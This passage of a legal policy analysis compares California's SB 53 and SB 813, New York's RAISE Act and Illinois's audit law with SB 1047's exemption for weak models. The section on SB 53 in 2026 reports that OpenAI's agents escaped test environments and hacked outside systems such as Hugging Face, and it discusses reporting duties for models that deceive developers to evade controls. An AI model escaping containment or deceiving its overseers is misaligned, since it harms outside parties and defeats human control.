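The same committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among several concessions to the bill's opponents. The committee called the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047. The maximum penalty is smaller, but the Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53 for a missing document even if nothing has gone wrong, whereas SB 1047's final text allowed penalties only after harm or when a threat was imminent.

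### Revenue as a substitute for capability

SB 1047's exemption spared companies whose models were behind the frontier, while SB 53 mostly spares companies with less money. In the enacted text's findings, the California Legislature describes its aim as "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which treats the two groups as one. They overlap, but a company's wealth doesn't determine how strong its models are.

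Suppose Developer B, whose model is weaker than A's, has revenue of $200 million. It publishes a page of basic facts but needs no framework. If a corporation with $2 billion in revenue then buys B, the full duties apply to the same model from the following year at the latest, although the model is no more dangerous.

The working group's report had warned against thresholds based on a company's general size, which it said could miss small developers of powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, and catch large firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The committee cited the report's doubts about compute thresholds when it added a revenue threshold of $100 million in July, and the September version of the bill raised this to $500 million.

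The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups quoted the warning back to the legislature. According to the committee's September analysis, they wanted SB 53 to focus on "model risk, not developer size". The Chamber had also complained about size thresholds in 2024. But SB 1047's exemption was an attempt to regulate by model risk, and the Chamber had said that no developer could obtain it. Its letter on SB 53 did not suggest another way to measure a model's risk.

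One clear advantage of a revenue threshold over the exemption is that a company knows its revenue, and the state can check it without deciding whether a model could help someone make a virus.

### False statements and honest mistakes

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A developer that gets something wrong has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

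| | SB 1047, text of 5 June 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Certificates filed with the state under penalty of perjury | Any statement about catastrophic risk, including public ones |
| Who answers for a false one | The person who signed, in a criminal court | The company, in a civil court |
| State of mind | Knowledge that the statement was false, or an unqualified claim without knowledge | No proof of knowledge needed |
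| Honest mistake | Not perjury | Excused if also reasonable |
| Maximum penalty | Four years in prison | $1 million, for large developers only |

SB 53's rule therefore covers more statements and more kinds of error than perjury does, with much milder consequences. Suppose a large developer gives its model one multiple-choice exam and then announces, sincerely but wrongly, that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. This is not perjury, because nobody made the statement under oath. Under SB 53 the company could still owe up to $1 million, since a reasonable company would not have claimed this after so little testing. If it had spent six weeks testing the model with outside experts and reached the same wrong conclusion, the exception would probably protect it.

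Unlike the good-faith rule in the California Legislature's June 2024 text, SB 53's exception does not set a 30-day deadline for reporting the error or make the developer stop operating the model until it complies. Presumably a developer that repeated the claim after learning the truth would lose its protection, because the new statement would not be in good faith.

The difference makes sense. A false exemption certificate left a model without a protocol or safeguards, so SB 1047 needed a way to put them in place as well as a way to excuse the mistake. A false statement under SB 53 misleads people but does not release the developer from any duty. Developers also have less incentive to call a model harmless under SB 53, though a company might still do it to reassure customers.

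The July draft had no good-faith exception. That month, the committee proposed higher penalties for knowing violations and 30 days to correct an unknowing violation that caused no harm. By September, a single maximum penalty had replaced the graduated penalties, and the bill included a good-faith exception. The committee lists the exception among the changes that addressed the opposition's concerns, but doesn't link it to the 2024 argument over perjury. The trade groups still wanted at least 60 days to correct violations, but the enacted law has no correction period.

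### The lessons that lawmakers stated

Wiener presented SB 53 as a response to the California Report. In a statement reprinted in the July analysis, he stressed that the bill covered only well-resourced companies at the frontier and would show that "safety does not stifle success". The committee described the bill as narrower than SB 1047, with a light-touch approach based on transparency. It noted that SB 53 would require developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to be able to do so. The enacted text does not include that disclosure requirement.

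Anthropic was more direct about the lessons of SB 1047. In its letter of support, quoted in the September analysis, it preferred disclosure to "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". SB 53 also allowed 15 days to report an incident, a deadline Anthropic had requested without success in 2024.

In July the committee compared developers to students who grade their own exams, and it proposed yearly independent audits from 2030. The legislature dropped the audits from the September version. The enacted law requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require an outsider to confirm their conclusions. In that respect, SB 53 relies on developers' own assessments about as much as the limited duty exemption did.

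Neither Wiener's statements nor the committee's summaries of SB 1047 mention the exemption. The summaries describe the version that Newsom vetoed, which no longer included it. Any lesson about the exemption must therefore be inferred from SB 53's text, and two inferences seem reasonable.

First, lighter duties make an exemption less necessary. Ryan Greenblatt had objected in 2024 that developers of weak models would have to pay for pointless precautions. Under SB 53, a small developer of a weak model has very little to do, and a large one mostly has to describe work leading companies already did voluntarily.

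Second, the drafters avoided a baseline that rises with each new model. SB 53 disregards the risk from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form only if the information comes from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. SB 1047's June 2024 definition allowed that argument if the rival's model was exempt or below the threshold.

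### SB 53 in 2026

Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company only had to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

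A larger dispute began that summer, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said the state was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

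Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that the complaint also alleges deceptive safety claims. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) described the allegations in more detail but did not mention SB 53. It is unclear whether the suit relies on that law. Public nuisance is a much older legal claim, and a court could decide the case on that basis without interpreting SB 53.

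According to Johnson, the state accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company", but SB 53 might not have required the company to report them. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the hacks injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, OpenAI had to report them only if a model had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The July draft would also have counted a loss of control that damaged property, but the legislature narrowed the definition in September 2025, less than a year before the hacks.

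The public cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027.

The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by the same date. The committee expected that the changes might include criteria based on what models can do. The department can only advise, so a capability test could return to California law this way only if the legislature passed an amendment.

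## New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 813

New York's RAISE Act initially resembled SB 1047, and its final version resembled SB 53. Neither version exempted weak models. The first draft of California's SB 813 on AI instead let private organisations certify models and protected the makers of certified models from lawsuits, but legislators removed that protection before Newsom signed the bill in September 2026.

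### The RAISE Act in June 2025

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. SB 1047 had adopted the same test a year earlier. The New York act's duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

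These developers had to write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted version. The bill text from the New York State Senate required the protocol to describe in detail how the developer would test whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) lists the other main duties, which were to adopt safeguards against such risks, review the protocol every year, and not release a model if its release would create an unreasonable risk.

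A developer with a weak model could meet the release rule easily but still had all the other duties. Developer B, the hypothetical company that spent $120 million on a model weaker than its rival's, would have needed a protocol and tests, like Developer A. SB 1047 treated B the same way after the exemption was dropped.

The June text used relative capability in one place, mainly to cover more models. A model distilled from a frontier model, meaning a smaller model trained with the help of the larger one or its outputs, also counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million and the result had "similar or equivalent capabilities".

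Suppose A spends $6 million distilling its $300 million model. The law covers the smaller model only if it is nearly as capable as the original. This condition was the closest the RAISE Act came to an exemption for low capability, and it helped only distilled models that were too small to be covered on their own. The definition did not say how to measure similarity, so A would have had to decide which abilities to compare, much as developers would have had to choose benchmarks under SB 1047.

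### Why the final law moved towards California's

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the text she signed still covered developers based on their computing costs, but that lawmakers had already agreed to use a revenue threshold instead. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

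| | Text passed in June 2025 | Law after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled models costing over $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the full duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
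| What the developer must describe | Its tests for unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its safeguards | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk |
| Who receives it | The public, with redactions, and the state | The public, with a separate disclosure statement to a new state office |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Exemption for a weak model | None | None |

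Hochul had first proposed replacing almost the whole bill with a version of California's SB 53. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill for months, and it would have died without her signature by the end of the year, which gave her leverage. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed to base the law on SB 53 but keep some of New York's stricter rules.

Companies also had a practical reason to want similar laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* noted that the closer match could help large developers comply in several states. As in California, the revenue test exempts a small company such as B from most of the duties.

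Federal pressure may also have contributed. Eight days before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his preference for light regulation. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that the federal government generally cannot override such laws without an act of Congress. The lobbying and California's existing law are enough to explain the rewrite.

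Zhang and colleagues found the two laws' wording nearly identical, but New York requires developers to describe their precautions "in detail" and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The higher penalty for repeat violations was also a compromise. Mondaq notes reports that Hochul preferred a flat $1 million.

The final RAISE Act exempts accredited universities doing academic research and Empire AI, a state research consortium. These exemptions depend on who developed a model, regardless of whether the developer can show that it is harmless.

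### SB 813's defence for certified models

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. In March its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the contents with a plan for private AI regulators. The new text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025), would require the Attorney General to designate one or more "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". These organizations would certify AI models and applications whose developers had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices for preventing injury and property damage.

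Certification was voluntary, but it gave developers an "affirmative defense to liability" if a certified model injured someone or damaged property. The defence defeated the claim even if the developer had been careless, unless it had committed intentional misconduct. The draft had no computing threshold, so the defence was available for any certified model, from a small medical chatbot to the largest model in the world.

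SB 1047's exemption lifted duties meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it gave developers no defence if an injured person sued them for negligence. SB 813 instead offered protection from existing negligence law to developers that sought certification, and it imposed no safety duties on those that did not.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 29 April, called the reward for certification "near total immunity". It described a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. A coalition of advocacy groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The drone's developer would be protected even if the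 Attorney General had already started to remove the certifier's designation.

### How the legal protection disappeared

McNerney agreed to weaken the defence at that hearing. The table shows what happened to it afterwards.

| Version of SB 813 | Who assessed the model | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Private organisations designated by the Attorney General | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
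| 1 May 2025 | The same organisations | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| 5 January 2026 | "Independent verification organizations" designated by a new state commission | None stated |
| 1 July 2026, with committee amendments | Auditors using the commission's standards | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |
| 9 September 2026, as signed | Auditors, some of them designated by the Government Operations Agency | The same |

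The presumption in the May version protected only developers and no longer covered the companies that used their models. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that an injured person could overcome it by introducing evidence that the court found contrary to it. This made the presumption much weaker than it sounds, because in an ordinary negligence case the injured person already has to show that the developer was careless, and the evidence for this would usually be enough to rebut the presumption. A certificate would have helped a developer most when the evidence against it was weak, and in those cases the developer would probably have won anyway.

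The bill stalled in 2025. That October, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a refined version would change the type of legal protection companies got. The January 2026 amendment removed the protection altogether, as successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The industry group TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it included the full defence, now complained that it "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

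Some legal effect returned in July, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had abolished SB 1047's exemption, added a clause about lawsuits over harm from AI (*SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). Under the clause, an audit of the system under the state's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The clause is in the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces.

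An outside certificate provided a defence in one draft and a presumption in another, but neither provision became law. What remains is close to what courts would do without the statute. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that a company could already tell a court it had followed a good safety standard, and that the court could decide how much this proved.

The enacted clause is also oddly worded, because it covers the fact that an audit took place but does not mention the result. A developer could tell a jury that it had hired an expert auditor. The injured person would then presumably want to show what the auditor found and whether the developer acted on it. A company that commissioned an audit and ignored it could therefore fare worse in court than if it had never had one.

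### What SB 813 does now

The enacted law no longer has anyone certify models. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating expert auditors as independent verification organisations, and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. It must also convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. Developers do not have to hire any of these auditors.

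Newsom signed AB 1405, a companion bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day. CIO Dive reported that it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

The two laws establish an AI auditing profession without yet requiring anyone to use it. By July 2026, lawmakers had removed compulsory AI audits from several California bills, and no such requirement had become law. The Assembly committee quoted a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit, which standards auditors must apply and how to keep auditors independent.

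### Outside certification compared with self-certification

Under SB 1047's exemption, the company that wanted to sell a model also decided whether the model was harmless. An outside assessor removes that conflict of interest but can have others. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, hoped to become a certifier under the bill and thought only a handful of organisations had the necessary expertise. The March 2025 draft required each certifier to audit its own independence every year and send the results to the Attorney General, who could not change the certifier's plan for certifying models.

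The enacted law is stricter. When deciding who qualifies, the agency must consider whether an auditor is free of the developer's control and does not depend on it for operations or management. An auditor may charge the developer market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so one known for harsh reports may find less work.

It is even harder for an assessor to be independent when it needs the developer's product to do its work. METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of McNerney's office, reported that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used was from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An outside body that depends on the company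 for its main tool is in a weaker position than one that doesn't, though this doesn't show that METR's conclusions were biased.

The legal protection a certificate gives also affects how carefully people assess models. Suppose lawsuits would cost a developer $5 million a year on average. One certifier demands $3 million of extra safety work, and another demands none. Under the March 2025 draft, both certificates give the same complete defence against those lawsuits, so the developer saves $3 million by choosing the lenient certifier. The Senate Judiciary Committee feared this kind of "race to the bottom". The Attorney General could revoke the designation of a certifier whose approved model caused significant harm, but only after the harm had occurred.

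Under the enacted law, a lenient audit is worth much less to a developer because a court can examine its quality. A careful audit is also worth less, so a developer may decide not to pay for either kind. SB 1047's exemption had a similar problem because it gave the most relief to developers that claimed it before testing anything.

The two systems also differ in who pays for a mistake. Under SB 1047, a developer could owe penalties for unreasonably claiming an exemption, and injured people could sue even if the mistake was reasonable. Under SB 813's March 2025 draft, the victims of a mistaken certificate would have borne the cost, and the certifier would have risked only its designation. The enacted law leaves the developer liable for its own carelessness, whatever the auditor concluded.

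Errors could also spread through outside certifiers, as they could from one exemption to the next under SB 1047. If five certifiers certified the whole industry and one of them used a flawed test for biological weapons, perhaps a fifth of all certified models would have had the same hidden weakness. Certifiers would at least have been better placed to notice such errors, since they would have seen results from several companies.

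### Illinois and other proposals

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as the third state law of its kind and says the audit requirement takes it significantly further than the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

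The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California and New York, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit duty therefore depends on computing power and revenue, not on whether a model is weaker than its competitors. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the first audits are in 2028 and that auditors must have proven expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. California's agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for designating expert auditors, so developers in Illinois may have few established auditors to choose from.

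An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, which is different from determining that a model is harmless. A developer could get a favorable report for a dangerous model if it had managed the danger as the law required, while sloppy procedures could lead to an unfavorable report even if the model were weak. A favorable report does not exempt the developer from the next year's audit.

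Other proposals also use outside assessors. TechNet told the Assembly committee that Ohio was considering independent verification organisations in HB 628 and that Connecticut was considering a pilot programme in SB 5. TechNet worried that developers would face conflicting sets of best practices. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year.

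Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the proposal that gives test results the most weight. In an essay that month, which the Assembly committee quoted, he argued that models above a computing threshold should have to be tested by a qualified third party. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that failed. Like SB 1047's exemption, this uses size to decide which models need a closer look and tests to decide what happens next. But an outsider would do the testing, and a developer whose model passed could release it but would still have later duties.

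### Stated lessons and similar wording

In its April 2025 analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee compared SB 813 directly with SB 1047. It wrote that SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for AI safety, though many people thought the standard too high. It said SB 813 did the opposite, because a developer had to do only enough to stay certified and then had no responsibility for the damage. The committee was describing the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed and did not mention the exemption. Its criticism of SB 813 would have fitted the exemption fairly well, since the exemption also rewarded developers for passing a test once.

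The Assembly committee did not present its 2026 amendments as a lesson from SB 1047 either. Its list of earlier attempts to require audits starts with SB 53, though the committee had added a yearly audit to SB 1047 at the same hearing where it removed the exemption.

Both bills probably drew on SB 1047 for some of their wording and penalties. The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, which match SB 1047's 10 and 30 percent for a model that cost $100 million. It also used SB 1047's terms "safety and security protocol" and "critical harm". SB 813 treats an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, and SB 1047's final text called the quality of a safety protocol "relevant but not conclusive" in judging reasonable care. However, all of these parts were in SB 1047 after June 2024, when the exemption had already been removed.
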